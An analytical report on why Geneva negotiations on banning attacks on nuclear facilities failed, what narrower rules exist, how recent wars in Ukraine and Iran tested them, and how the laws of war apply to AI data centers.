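In 1988 the IAEA's secretariat wrote to the committee offering technical help with a ban on armed attacks. Zaleski reports that the committee agreed to keep the matter under review, and mentions no later use of the offer. The help could have been useful to Contact Group B, whose members disagreed about thresholds in megawatts and becquerels. But the agency could have told them only how much harm an attack on a given plant might do. Governments would still have had to decide how dangerous a plant must be before they would promise not to attack it.

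The General Assembly also widened the committee's task in 1988. It passed two resolutions on the dumping of nuclear waste and asked the Conference to consider deliberate dumping in its talks on radiological weapons. By 1992 one version of Contact Group A's draft treaty would have forbidden governments to spread radioactive material, "including radioactive waste", in order to cause harm.

According to Zaleski, neither contact group made any real progress in 1989. The debate moved to New York, where Iraq proposed a General Assembly resolution on banning attacks on nuclear facilities, although it had bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr a few years before. The United States voted against the draft, explaining, Horibe reports, that it had not concluded that such attacks should come under additional legal measures and did not want to prejudge the outcome of the Geneva discussions. On 15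 December the Assembly nevertheless urged agreement on a ban, as Carnahan notes in *Protecting Nuclear Facilities from Military Attack*, probably by adopting Iraq's text.

The American explanation was procedurally reasonable, but it left supporters of a ban with nowhere to press their case. The United States deferred to the Geneva talks when it was in New York, but it had avoided taking a final position in Geneva since the early 1980s.

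### The bombing of Tuwaitha

In January 1991, in the first days of the Gulf War, American forces bombed the research center at Tuwaitha, where Israel had destroyed the Osirak reactor almost ten years earlier. This time the targets included a research reactor that was operating, according to Horibe.

The bombing went well beyond Tuwaitha. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the United States attacked numerous Iraqi nuclear facilities, but many of the bombs missed, and some plants survived partly because the Americans did not know they existed or where they were. The misses supported the West German experts who had worried in 1982 about stray bombs. The undiscovered plants showed a limit of the proposed register, because a government that hides a site will not list it.

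Other governments reacted very differently than they had in 1981. The Security Council had condemned Israel's raid, but it authorized the 1991 war. According to a 31 January headline in the trade newsletter *Nucleonics Week*, which Carnahan cites, the bombing had provoked "No Safeguards Debate".

A few months later, when Slovenia and Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991, fighting broke out within a few kilometers of the working nuclear power plant at Krško, near the border between the two republics. Yugoslavia was a member of the Conference, and one of its diplomats coordinated Contact Group A the following year.

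Neither event led Contact Group B to change its thresholds for reactors or its three versions of the main promise. The raid on Osirak had brought Sweden's proposal new supporters, but the raid on Tuwaitha seems to have brought none. Perhaps few governments wanted to defend Iraq, especially after inspectors uncovered its secret weapons program.

### The request for guidance

In 1992 the Conference on Disarmament concentrated on finishing a treaty against chemical weapons, and its other committees cut back their work. The members agreed that this should not set a precedent. According to the Conference's report for that year, the committee on radiological weapons met four times and Contact Group B five times.

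The committee's chairman, Serguei Batsanov of Russia, presented its report in August. He said that neither group had made much progress for several years, according to the Yearbook of the United Nations (1993). He also said the members still had not settled the fundamental question of which facilities a treaty against attacks would protect. The committee asked the Conference to set it up again in 1993 and to give it guidance on organizing its work.

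Asking the Conference for guidance was unlikely to help, because the Conference consisted of the same governments as the committee and could give guidance only by consensus. Governments that could not agree on the treaty in the committee would have had to agree on instructions in the plenary.

That autumn Belgium, Canada, Russia and Sweden sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the subject. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it without a vote and included the text in its report, the UN General Assembly's *General and Complete Disarmament* (1992). The full Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in December, asking the Conference to continue negotiating "with a view to the prompt conclusion of its work" and noting the request for guidance.

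On 17 January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at another Iraqi nuclear site, at Zaafaraniyah near Baghdad. Four days later the Conference on Disarmament adopted its program for the year. The president's statement, reproduced in the Conference's 1993 report, kept radiological weapons on the agenda but set up committees on only four other subjects: a nuclear test ban, preventing an arms race in outer space, assurances to states without nuclear weapons, and openness about armaments. The statement left open what the members might later decide about the remaining items, but they never set up the committee on radiological weapons again.

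### Linkage, scope and detail

Horibe puts linkage first among the causes. In her account, the members never settled whether the ban on attacks belonged in the weapons treaty or elsewhere, drafting went slowly, and governments gradually gave the subject a lower priority. Linkage explains much about the years before 1987, when disputes over the form of a treaty took up much of the committee's time, but less about the years that followed, when each ban had its own contact group.

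Contact Group A did not finish its text, and its members' disputes had nothing to do with attacks on reactors. If linkage had been the main obstacle, at least one group should have finished and then waited for the other. Batsanov called Group A's draft advanced, and the superpowers had agreed on its main terms in 1979, but the 1992 draft still had two versions of the central promise and two definitions of a radiological weapon. Some delegations also thought the treaty should not include a clause obliging the parties to negotiate urgently for an end to the nuclear arms race.

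Linkage may still have hindered the talks indirectly. A footnote to Contact Group B's last record preserved every delegation's position on linkage, so a government could have helped finish the weapons treaty and then refused to adopt it until the ban on attacks was ready. The prospect of such a refusal may have discouraged work on both, though no document shows a government holding back for this reason.

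The evidence for disagreement over scope is much more direct, because the rival clauses are in writing and were still there in 1992. Carnahan's point about containment helps to explain why a ban on releases did not become the compromise. Scope is where the talks got stuck, but negotiators often start with incompatible texts, so something else must explain why six years of meetings did so little to narrow the disagreement.

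In a personal comment in 1987, quoted by Horibe, Ryukichi Imai, who represented Japan in the talks, called a ban on attacks an important idea and thought it best to turn it somehow into an internationally accepted principle. He warned that once negotiators began to work out the legal and technical details, complicated problems would arise and the matter would get out of hand. Horibe considers this an important lesson of the failure.

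Imai was right about much of what followed, as the thresholds, the register and the clauses on safeguards each produced a new dispute. But the ban on attacking any nuclear facility came close to the simple principle he wanted, and the members could not agree on that either, probably because it would have protected military reactors too. Such a principle may work better between two neighbors than among 40 states that include all the nuclear powers. India and Pakistan signed a short agreement of this kind in 1988.

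The chemical weapons talks also raised complicated problems, but governments worked through them and the Conference finished a treaty. The treaty runs to more than 170 pages and includes rules for inspecting civilian industry, while Contact Group B's record takes up fewer than eight pages.

### Existing law and the freedom to strike

The footnote on linkage also left open whether nuclear facilities needed more legal protection, and one view was that the members should first discuss the existing agreements further. Twelve years after Sweden raised the subject, the members had not formally agreed that the law had a gap. Horibe stresses that no member denied the need for stronger international rules. That may be true, but under the consensus rule a government that takes no position can hold up a treaty for as long as one that objects.

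The United States had not concluded that new law was necessary, but it can't have been satisfied with Article 56, the strictest existing rule. It had not joined the First Additional Protocol, and Horibe notes that it saw many problems with the article. In 1987 the Reagan administration argued publicly against ratifying the Protocol. George Aldrich, who had led the American delegation that negotiated it, published a reply in 1991 that also covered Article 56. Because the United States rejected the article, it was bound only by the general law of war. American policy therefore seems to reflect a preference for leaving the decision to the attacker.

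That preference may have come partly from a wish to keep the option of attacking reactors. The United States attacked Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991 and 1993, and a promise without exceptions might have outlawed some of those attacks.

The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, and some evidence counts against it. The American position was the same in 1983 as in 1989, well before the war with Iraq. The ban on releases would also probably have allowed the raid on Tuwaitha, so a government that wanted only to keep such raids legal could have supported it. The ban's supporters are not named in the record, so it is unclear whether the United States was among them.

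No government is known to have said during the talks that it wanted to remain free to bomb reactors. A government that wanted this would have had little reason to say so, so the lack of such statements does not settle whether any did. Israel had the most obvious interest in keeping the option, but it could not have blocked a treaty because it was not a member of the Conference. It applied to join only around the time the talks ended.

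France took no part in Contact Group B in 1992, "as in the past", according to the United Nations, and was probably the unnamed government that had refused to join the group on attacks in 1983. It got nearly three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, so it had more to protect than almost any other member. It had also supplied Osirak. Its reason for staying away is not in the available documents. The other members negotiated without France, but they could not have adopted a treaty if it had objected.

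### The consensus rule and the chemical weapons treaty

The consensus rule alone does not seem to explain the failure. It allowed any member to stop a treaty, but the same members finished the chemical weapons treaty under the same rule in 1992. The table compares the three bans the Conference tried to write.

| | Chemical weapons | Radiological weapons | Attacks on nuclear facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
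| Had governments used the weapon or made such attacks in the 1980s? | Yes, notably Iraq | No | Yes, including Israel, Iran and Iraq |
| Did the United States and the Soviet Union agree on the main terms? | Largely; in 1990 they agreed to destroy most of their stocks | Yes, in 1979 | No |
| Text in 1992 | Complete treaty | Draft with rival versions of the main clauses | List of clauses with three rival promises |

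Chemical weapons were the only case in which a weapon was already in use and the two largest military powers largely agreed on what to do about it. Both superpowers supported a ban on radiological weapons, but no army had them. Reactors had been attacked, but the United States was not convinced that this required a treaty. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the chemical weapons talks had other advantages, such as stocks that inspectors could find and count. Still, the comparison suggests that governments could overcome the consensus rule when the great powers wanted a result and the problem was urgent.

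The consensus rule did affect how the talks on attacks failed. A delegation that disliked a clause could add its own version and leave both in the record, without having to defeat the original. In New York the United States had to vote against Iraq's resolution and explain its vote, but in Geneva it could let alternative versions accumulate. The rule also let any government veto the committee's annual renewal, but none did between 1987 and 1992, so the talks did not end because a single government blocked them.

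Supporters of a treaty could get around the Conference's consensus rule by taking a finished text to the General Assembly. Supporters of the nuclear test ban did this in 1996 after India blocked the treaty in the Conference, and the Assembly adopted it by a large majority. Supporters of a ban on attacks could not have done the same in 1992 because they had no finished text.

### Low priority

The Conference's choices in 1993 are the best evidence that governments did not care enough about the subject. Horibe thinks the members needed to move smoothly to their next negotiation once the chemical weapons treaty was finished, so radiological weapons were no longer a priority. Zaleski adds that the Conference changed how it adopted its agenda and simplified its program of work that year.

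The next negotiation was on a nuclear test ban. Russia, France and the United States had all suspended testing by the end of 1992, and in August 1993 the Conference on Disarmament gave its test ban committee a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Sweden, which had complained in 1981 that the superpowers refused such talks, had already submitted a complete draft in June. It had been the first to propose a ban on attacks, but it had long considered a test ban more important. No document shows that Sweden dropped the ban on attacks to pursue the test ban, and it had cosponsored the resolution on radiological weapons only months before. But its diplomats, like those of every smaller delegation, had limited time. The Conference's report for 1993 devotes 11 pages to the test ban and one paragraph to radiological weapons.

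Low priority better explains why the talks ended than why they had failed to produce a treaty by then. Governments cared enough to send diplomats to discuss attacks on nuclear facilities year after year, but no government had both the influence and the determination to make the others compromise. The Soviet Union had accepted a combined treaty in 1985, but as far as the record shows, it did not propose its own text on attacks that year or press the United States to accept one. The states that most wanted the ban, in the Group of 21, had little to offer the United States in exchange. If the members had been close to agreement in 1992, they would have found the committee much harder to abandon.

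The link with radiological weapons probably hurt the ban on attacks at this point, whatever its earlier effect. The two subjects still shared one committee and one agenda item, so when interest in the weapons treaty ran out, the ban on attacks lost its place too. Zaleski concluded in 2011 that the Conference seemed to have "no serious interest" in negotiating a ban on radiological weapons. He considered them militarily useless, partly because radiation would take too long to disable enemy troops. He thought the members should reconsider whether to keep the item on the agenda, and warned that earlier treaties on exotic weapons, such as the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, had soon been practically forgotten. His judgment did not cover attacks on reactors, which had happened repeatedly, but the committee's title and mandate mentioned only the weapons.

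In 1994 the Conference set up the same four committees as in 1993. ACRONYM Reports, a British series on arms control, says that only the one on the test ban had a negotiating mandate and calls the others "little more than acrimonious talk shops". Germany tried to revive the subject of radiological weapons in 2002, when it held the Conference's presidency and governments feared that terrorists might use a dirty bomb. Its discussion paper advised against simply resuming the work of 1992, but the Conference did not follow up on the paper.

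## What rules against attacking nuclear facilities exist instead, and have they held?

On 31 December 1988, between two of Contact Group B's annual sessions, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan signed a short, three-article agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. In a chapter of Hegewisch (2026), *AI, Space, Nuclear Risks and Arms Control*, the arms-control researcher Oliver Meier describes it as the only agreement of its kind between two states. He finds no global, legally binding treaty that comprehensively bans attacks on nuclear facilities. Governments have instead agreed on narrower rules, which they could do because each one bound few states, covered few sites or created no legal duty.

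### India and Pakistan

In the early 1980s, Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Osirak. In December 1985, Indian Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and Pakistani President Zia ul-Haq promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. The two countries put the promise in writing three years later, and it came into force in January 1991.

Each country must refrain from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly," any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation in the other. The agreement covers power and research reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and any other place with nuclear fuel or significant quantities of radioactive material. It sets no numerical threshold for power or radioactivity, and it covers sites whether or not they are peaceful or open to inspectors. Every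 1 January, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its sites.

These two governments could leave out matters that the Geneva delegates had argued about for years. Each had plants within reach of the other's aircraft, so each gave up the option of attacking and gained the same protection. Neither had opened all its plants to the IAEA, so neither had a reason to demand safeguards. Each government gives its list only to the other, so the lists don't provide anyone else with a set of targets.

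The agreement also has weaknesses that a larger group might not have accepted. Neither side can challenge the other's list or inspect a site, and the text has no procedure for complaints. It covers only actions "aimed at" damage, so neither a stray bomb nor a threat would violate it.

The two governments have exchanged lists every year since 1992, including during the crisis of 2001–2002, when they massed troops on the border. The agreement faced its hardest test in May 2025, when the two countries fought for four days and India struck several Pakistani air bases. Rumors spread that India had also hit Kirana Hills, an area near the Sargodha air base that has long had links to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. The Indian air force denied it, and the IAEA said it knew of no radiation release from any Pakistani facility. On 1 January 2026, the governments exchanged lists for the 35th time.

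The India-Pakistan agreement has the best record of any rule against attacking nuclear facilities, but it may not deserve all the credit. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and each would have to fear nuclear retaliation if it attacked the other's reactors. Still, the lists of facilities they exchange under the agreement give each air force the coordinates to avoid, which fear of retaliation alone could not do.

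### The clause in the African treaty

The Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a zone free of nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1996 and came into force in 2009. Under Article 11, each party promises not to take, assist or encourage any action aimed at an armed attack on nuclear installations in the zone, "by conventional or other means". The treaty's definition of an installation is about as broad as the one India and Pakistan use. Meier notes that no other treaty on a nuclear-weapon-free zone has such a clause.

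Sweden had tried something similar in Geneva when it asked to include a ban on attacks in a treaty that other governments wanted for different reasons. The approach worked in Africa because the parties gave up almost nothing by accepting the clause. The continent had one nuclear power station, at Koeberg in South Africa, and a handful of research reactors, and no African government was known to be planning to bomb any of them.

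Article 11 of the Treaty of Pelindaba, which bans attacks on nuclear installations in Africa, does little because most of the states with the aircraft and missiles to destroy a reactor there are outside the continent. The treaty has protocols for the nuclear-weapon states, but these cover the use and testing of nuclear weapons, so an American or French air raid with conventional bombs would not break them. Article 11 would not have covered the one serious attack on South Africa's Koeberg plant either, because it binds only states. The armed wing of the African National Congress set off bombs there in December 1982, before the reactors had fuel.

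### What the Security Council and the IAEA have declared

In June 1981, the Security Council unanimously passed resolution 487, which condemned the Osirak raid. The Council also called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof" and to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards, and it said Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States could vote for the resolution because Iraq had given up its demand for sanctions.

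The resolution condemned one raid by one state as a breach of the UN Charter's ban on force, and it set no general rule against attacking reactors. When Israel destroyed the al-Kibar reactor in 2007, the Council did nothing. Syria denied that the building was a nuclear facility, so it could not credibly invoke the precedent.

The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all the agency's members, went further. Meier counts four resolutions between 1981 and 1990 and a fifth in 2009. In 1985 the conference said that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility, or threat of one, violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's own statute. In 1990 it added that an attack on a safeguarded facility would require the Security Council to act immediately. The 2009 text, a consensus decision, applied to installations "during operation or under construction". The members of the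 Non-Proliferation Treaty called on all states to abide by it at their 2010 review conference.

These texts would have covered Osirak, which the Geneva thresholds would have left out because the reactor had never started. Governments could accept the wider scope because the General Conference cannot make binding law on the use of force or make the Security Council act. The texts also did not have to define a peaceful facility, which the delegates in Geneva never managed to do.

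Iran has tried to strengthen this language. In September 2023, its delegate asked the General Conference to state that all attacks on or near peaceful nuclear sites, "including cyberattacks", violate the Charter, according to an IAEA committee record (2023). Iran had a particular interest in cyberattacks because the Stuxnet program had wrecked centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant around 2010.

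### Who is bound by Article 56

More than 170 states, including Russia and Ukraine, have joined the First Additional Protocol, so its Article 56 applies as treaty law to the war in Ukraine. Meier lists India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and the United States as states with nuclear facilities that have not ratified the protocol. Article 56 therefore did not apply as treaty law to the fighting between India and Pakistan or to any of the main parties in the recent wars over Iran's nuclear program.

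Some members have also limited what they accepted. Britain and France declared that they could not promise absolute protection for installations that contribute to an enemy's war effort. Only a looser customary rule, which the International Committee of the Red Cross formulated in a 2005 study, applies to states outside the Protocol. It requires anyone attacking such an installation to take particular care to avoid a release.

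Governments found it much easier to outlaw attacks by individuals than attacks by their own armed forces. One convention against nuclear terrorism and another on the physical protection of nuclear material, which Meier includes in the patchwork of rules, oblige states to punish individuals who sabotage a nuclear plant. Both conventions do not cover the actions of armed forces during a war.

### Attempts to reopen the question

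Germany tried to revive the subject in the Conference on Disarmament with *Radiological Weapons* (2002), a paper about terrorists with dirty bombs. Germany asked whether a treaty could keep radioactive material away from them and whether states could agree on a definition of a radiological weapon. It suggested a weapon that contains radioactive material but does not use it for a nuclear explosion. An ordinary bomb dropped on a reactor contains no radioactive material, so the definition would have excluded the attacks that Sweden had worried about, which the paper does not mention.

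In 2023, the United States proposed a UN General Assembly resolution calling on all states not to use, develop, produce or stockpile radiological weapons, and urging the Conference to start negotiating a binding ban on their use. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 159 votes to 5, with 13 abstentions (United Nations, *First Committee Chair, Concluding Session, Says World without Bedrock Treaties Banning Weapons*). Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria voted against.

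In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a treaty against making, keeping and using radiological weapons. The American text in 2023 called for negotiations only on banning their use, which Latvia, speaking for a group of sponsors, said would avoid the complications of a broader negotiation. Iran proposed amendments to restore the broader scope, and the committee rejected them by 60 votes to 15, with 78 abstentions. Egypt abstained on the resolution, partly because the weapons had no agreed definition and no known use in battle. Delegates from Yugoslavia and Brazil had made much the same complaint in 1981. Neither the American text, as the United Nations summarized it, nor Iran's amendments dealt with attacks on nuclear facilities, although Russian troops had by then held one for more than a year and a half.

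The vote sent the subject back to a body that was barely working. Mexico's delegate pointed out that the Conference had not fulfilled its mandate for 25 years. In a 2022 decision, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Conference had recognized a "longstanding impasse" on starting negotiations on any item. In 2024 and 2025 it had a group that covered radiological weapons and two other agenda items. In 2025 that group held seven half-day meetings and discussed "areas of possible convergence" but did not negotiate. Two of the meetings were on 24 and 26 June, just after American aircraft had bombed three nuclear sites in Iran.

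In September 2025 Iran submitted a draft resolution on attacks to the IAEA General Conference together with Belarus, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities* (2025). Cuba and Zimbabwe also sponsored it. The draft reaffirmed that all states must refrain from attacking or threatening peaceful nuclear facilities in other countries. It also "strongly condemned" the attacks of June 2025 as a clear violation of international law.

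Iran withdrew the draft on 18 September, just before the vote, and deferred it for a year. Naharnet's *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure* (2025) reports, citing Western diplomats, that the United States had lobbied hard against the draft and had raised the possibility of cutting its funding for the agency if the resolution passed and the members moved to curtail Israel's rights. There was a precedent for such a move, because the agency had suspended technical assistance to Israel after the Osirak raid. The American envoy, Howard Solomon, said the draft distorted international law and would have been "overwhelmingly defeated".

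Nobody can check that prediction, but the draft did combine a general rule with a judgment on a particular war. The 2009 decision contained only the general rule, and it passed by consensus even though Israel's raid on al-Kibar had prompted it. The same problem had arisen at the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where Russia alone blocked the final document because of its language about the Zaporizhzhia plant. Meier reports that China tried to persuade Russia to accept the compromise. A government that has just attacked or occupied a nuclear facility will probably resist any text that describes what it did.

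The next General Conference, in September 2026, agreed on none of the five resolutions it traditionally passes on the agency's work, including those on nuclear safety and safeguards, according to Russia's mission in Vienna, quoted by RIA Novosti (2026). The mission did not say what had become of Iran's deferred draft. PressTV's *Iran calls for ‘zero-tolerance’ policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA* (2026) reported that Iran called at the conference for a "zero-tolerance policy" on such attacks. The members did adopt an Egyptian resolution on applying safeguards to all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026).

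### The occupation of Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops took the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, on the night of 3 March 2022. They hit a training building and set it on fire while at least one of the six reactors was running. Ukrainian staff kept operating the plant under Russian control, and all six reactors have since shut down.

In 1982, West German experts predicted that an invader would want to capture a nuclear power plant intact because it was so valuable. Neither they nor the drafters of Article 56 considered what would happen afterward, and the article has no rule for an army that occupies a plant. When IAEA experts arrived at the Zaporizhzhia plant in September 2022, they found Russian military vehicles in the turbine halls.

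The more persistent danger has been losing power, because even a shut-down reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel. By October 2025 the plant had lost all external power ten times, the last time for about a month, while diesel generators ran the pumps. Meier quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, calling the situation "highly precarious" that month.

Grossi has tried to fill the gap with principles that need no treaty. In March 2022 he set out seven "pillars" of nuclear safety in wartime, including secure off-site power and staff who can work without undue pressure. In May 2023 he asked Russia and Ukraine to observe five further principles at Zaporizhzhia, starting with a ban on attacks on or from the plant. He had also proposed a protection zone around the site, much like the zones West Germany considered in 1982, but the two sides never agreed on one. The principles are not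 binding, but they give the agency's staff at the plant a standard to use in their reports.

The war has also damaged other nuclear plants. In February 2025 a drone tore a hole in the outer shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl, with no increase in radiation outside. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In August 2025 Russian defenses shot down a Ukrainian drone over the Kursk plant, and the explosion damaged a transformer and forced one reactor to halve its output.

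### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, saying that Iran was close to having nuclear weapons. The United States joined on 22 June, striking the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israel also hit the unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak. A second war began in February 2026. These four sites were among the targets across the two wars, according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*. Meier writes that several strikes landed near the Bushehr power reactor in March and April 2026, and that Iran hit targets close to Israel's Dimona reactor.

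Governments disagree about whether the Iranian sites were under safeguards when they were attacked. Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026) reports that China's representative at the IAEA said they were in both wars. Meier reports that some American allies say they were not, and use this to distinguish the strikes from Russia's attacks in Ukraine. China's claim is the stronger one for June 2025, because inspectors were still working in Iran, although Iran had restricted their access and the agency's board had found it in breach of its obligations the day before Israel struck. The claim is weaker for 2026, because Iran had suspended cooperation with the agency after the first war.

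Attacking the sites made them harder to inspect. Iran has since let the agency into unaffected sites, such as Bushehr, but has kept it out of the bombed ones and has not updated its reports on nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The agency can no longer account for the more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium it believed Iran had. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible."

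In September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The American ambassador said that "safeguards obligations are not optional". The agency's members thus voted to enforce the inspection rules a year after Iran had failed to get a vote on the bombing. The two rules differ in legal force, since Iran had accepted safeguards by treaty and the ban on attacks rests on declarations. But a country deciding whether to admit inspectors will notice that safeguards did not prevent the bombing.

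### What the 1990 draft would have forbidden

The table applies the three promises in Contact Group B's record to these events. It assumes that all the states involved had joined the treaty and that the owners had registered every site that met the lower thresholds.

| Event | Ban on attacking listed sites | Ban on attacking any facility | Ban on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian seizure of Zaporizhzhia, 2022 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
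| Drone strike on the Chernobyl shelter, 2025 | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Damage to the Kursk transformer, 2025 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, 2025–2026 | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Strikes on the unfinished Arak reactor, 2025–2026 | Not forbidden | Unclear | Not forbidden |
| Strikes near Bushehr, 2026 | Only if aimed at the plant or disrupting it | Only if aimed at the plant or disrupting it | Not forbidden |
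| Iranian strikes near Dimona, 2026 | Only if aimed at the reactor or disrupting it | Only if aimed at the reactor or disrupting it | Not forbidden |

The seizure of Zaporizhzhia counts because the draft defined an attack to include any interference with a plant's operation. The Kursk case counts for the same reason, wherever the drone was heading. Chernobyl is less certain because the ruined reactor would have had to qualify as a waste deposit, and the drafters had not thought about a site of that kind.

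As far as anyone has shown, none of these events would have broken the ban on radioactive releases that supporters of the mass-destruction criterion preferred. In 2025, the IAEA found contamination inside Natanz but no rise in radiation outside the site. Both sides could have fought these wars as they did under that ban.

The strikes on Natanz and Fordow also fall outside the ban on attacking listed sites, because the list left out enrichment plants. Only the broadest promise would have protected the sites that Israel and the United States most wanted to destroy. The India-Pakistan agreement names enrichment plants, so if Iran and Israel had signed the same text, the raids on Natanz would clearly have breached it.

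### Is the norm failing?

Meier argues that the norm against attacking nuclear facilities is eroding. Smaller states made most of the attacks in the 1980s and 1990s, but now Russia and the United States seem to regard such facilities as legitimate targets. Attackers also used to choose plants that were not yet operating, but now they hit operating ones. Meier expects more targets because more countries want nuclear power and may scatter small reactors in places that are hard to defend, and notes that the number of armed conflicts has been rising for 25 years.

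The first two points are a little too simple. The United States bombed Tuwaitha in 1991, when one of the reactors there was operating, so a great power had attacked a working nuclear site before the Geneva talks ended. Other governments' responses have changed more clearly. In 1981 the United States voted to condemn an ally's raid. In 2025 it took part in the raids and lobbied against a condemnation, and Germany's chancellor said that Israel had done "the dirty work for all of us". Meier holds that a norm depends on how third parties react to violations as well as on whether states obey it, and by that test the decline of this norm is hard to dispute.

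States have mostly spared operating power reactors, the facilities whose destruction could contaminate a region. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants repeatedly, but in October 2026 the Arms Control Association still counted the Bushehr power plant as unaffected. When an Israeli military spokesman said in June 2025 that Israel had struck Bushehr, the military quickly withdrew the statement as a mistake. India and Pakistan left each other's power stations alone. Even at Zaporizhzhia, no one is known to have tried to break open a reactor core.

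Self-interest could explain much of this restraint without any norm. Fallout from Bushehr would threaten the seawater that the Gulf states desalinate for drinking, and Russian engineers work at the plant. Its reactor was also of little use for a weapons program, so Israel had no strong reason to destroy it. Treaty membership does not explain the pattern, because Israel and the United States, which are not bound by Article 56, left Bushehr standing, while Russia, which is bound by it, fought its way into a working plant.

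Attackers have nonetheless distinguished between large reactors and enrichment plants, much as supporters of the mass-destruction criterion wanted to do in Geneva. This distinction gives weak protection because a drone or missile aimed at something near a power reactor can miss its target, as the West German experts warned. Strikes in 2026 came closer to Bushehr than those in 2025.

Scholars disagree about whether a new treaty would help. Meier quotes Michal Onderco and Clara Egger, who say that humanitarian law's protection of nuclear facilities is already "detailed and unambiguous" and that the problem is compliance. They fear that more treaties would politicize the law further. Their argument is good for Zaporizhzhia, where Article 56 applied and did not stop the fighting, but much weaker for Natanz, which Article 56 does not cover. Ludovica Castelli and Olamide Samuel answer that the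 existing provisions leave states too free to justify their attacks. Muhammed Ali Alkiş accepts that a new rule might not be enforced but thinks it would make attacks harder to present as legitimate.

Most of the experts Meier surveys agree that a treaty is out of reach for now. He infers from the opposition of Russia and the United States that both want to stay free to attack nuclear facilities. Russia's record complicates that inference, because it sponsored Iran's draft resolution in 2025 while its troops were occupying the Zaporizhzhia plant. But the draft referred to facilities "in other countries", and Russia claims the plant as its own, so it could have voted for the resolution without conceding anything about Ukraine.

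## What protects AI data centers from attack today, and who wants that changed?

AI data centers have less legal protection than nuclear power stations. No treaty mentions them, and the laws of war contain nothing like Article 56 for them. In wartime the rules for ordinary buildings apply, and in peacetime the UN Charter's ban on force between states does. This mattered little until March 2026, when Iran attacked commercial data centers in the Gulf. Russia and Ukraine bombed each other's data centers that autumn. American strategists have been arguing over whether the great powers should promise not to attack the largest AI sites or deliberately leave them open to attack.

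### How the laws of war treat a data center

The law of war permits attacks only on military objectives and protects all other objects as civilian. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis written soon after the Gulf strikes, applies this rule to data centers. Under Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but customary international law binds them to the same definition.

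Whether a data center counts as a military target usually depends on how armed forces use it or are about to use it. A contract between the owner and a defense ministry is not enough, because the particular building has to serve the armed forces. A site that stores military intelligence, helps to plan operations or runs military AI would count, but one that only holds personnel records for civilian park rangers would not.

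A data center does not become a target because engineers once trained a language model there that an army later used in war. On that reading, a training cluster could stay civilian while the ordinary cloud site where the army runs the finished model became a lawful target. The exemption is narrow because training or updating a military system during the war is military use, and companies update their models often. The US Defense Department also accepts attacks on industries that sustain an enemy's war effort. Many lawyers elsewhere reject this reading, which could allow attacks on data centers that never handle military work.

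An attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian has to presume that it is, a rule the Defense Department accepts in its manual. How much doubt rules out an attack depends on the value of the target, the chance of a mistake and the harm a mistake would do. That judgment is unusually hard for data centers, because outsiders can rarely tell what runs on the servers.

Many cloud sites serve both soldiers and civilians. Under the prevailing view, military use of one part makes the whole building a lawful target. *Dual-Purpose Objects*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war center, instead calls for assessing the building, the servers and the data separately. A drone cannot strike them separately, so the legality of an attack depends largely on proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain.

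The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of such a building as civilian harm, at least where an attacker cannot hit one part alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does count it, and expects attackers to use a less destructive method where feasible, such as a cyber operation against particular servers. If a drone burned a bank's servers along with an army's, the ICRC would weigh the bank's loss against the attack, but the United States would not.

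Neither view gives much weight to the services a data center provides, because the rules developed around harm to people and buildings. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, compared national positions on cyber operations and found that governments disagree about whether data is an "object" at all. Lawyers have not settled whether an attacker must consider a loss of function that causes no injury or physical damage. An attacker would have to consider foreseeable harm to patients if a hospital lost its records, but would not have to consider people in Dubai losing access to their bank accounts unless they went hungry as a result.

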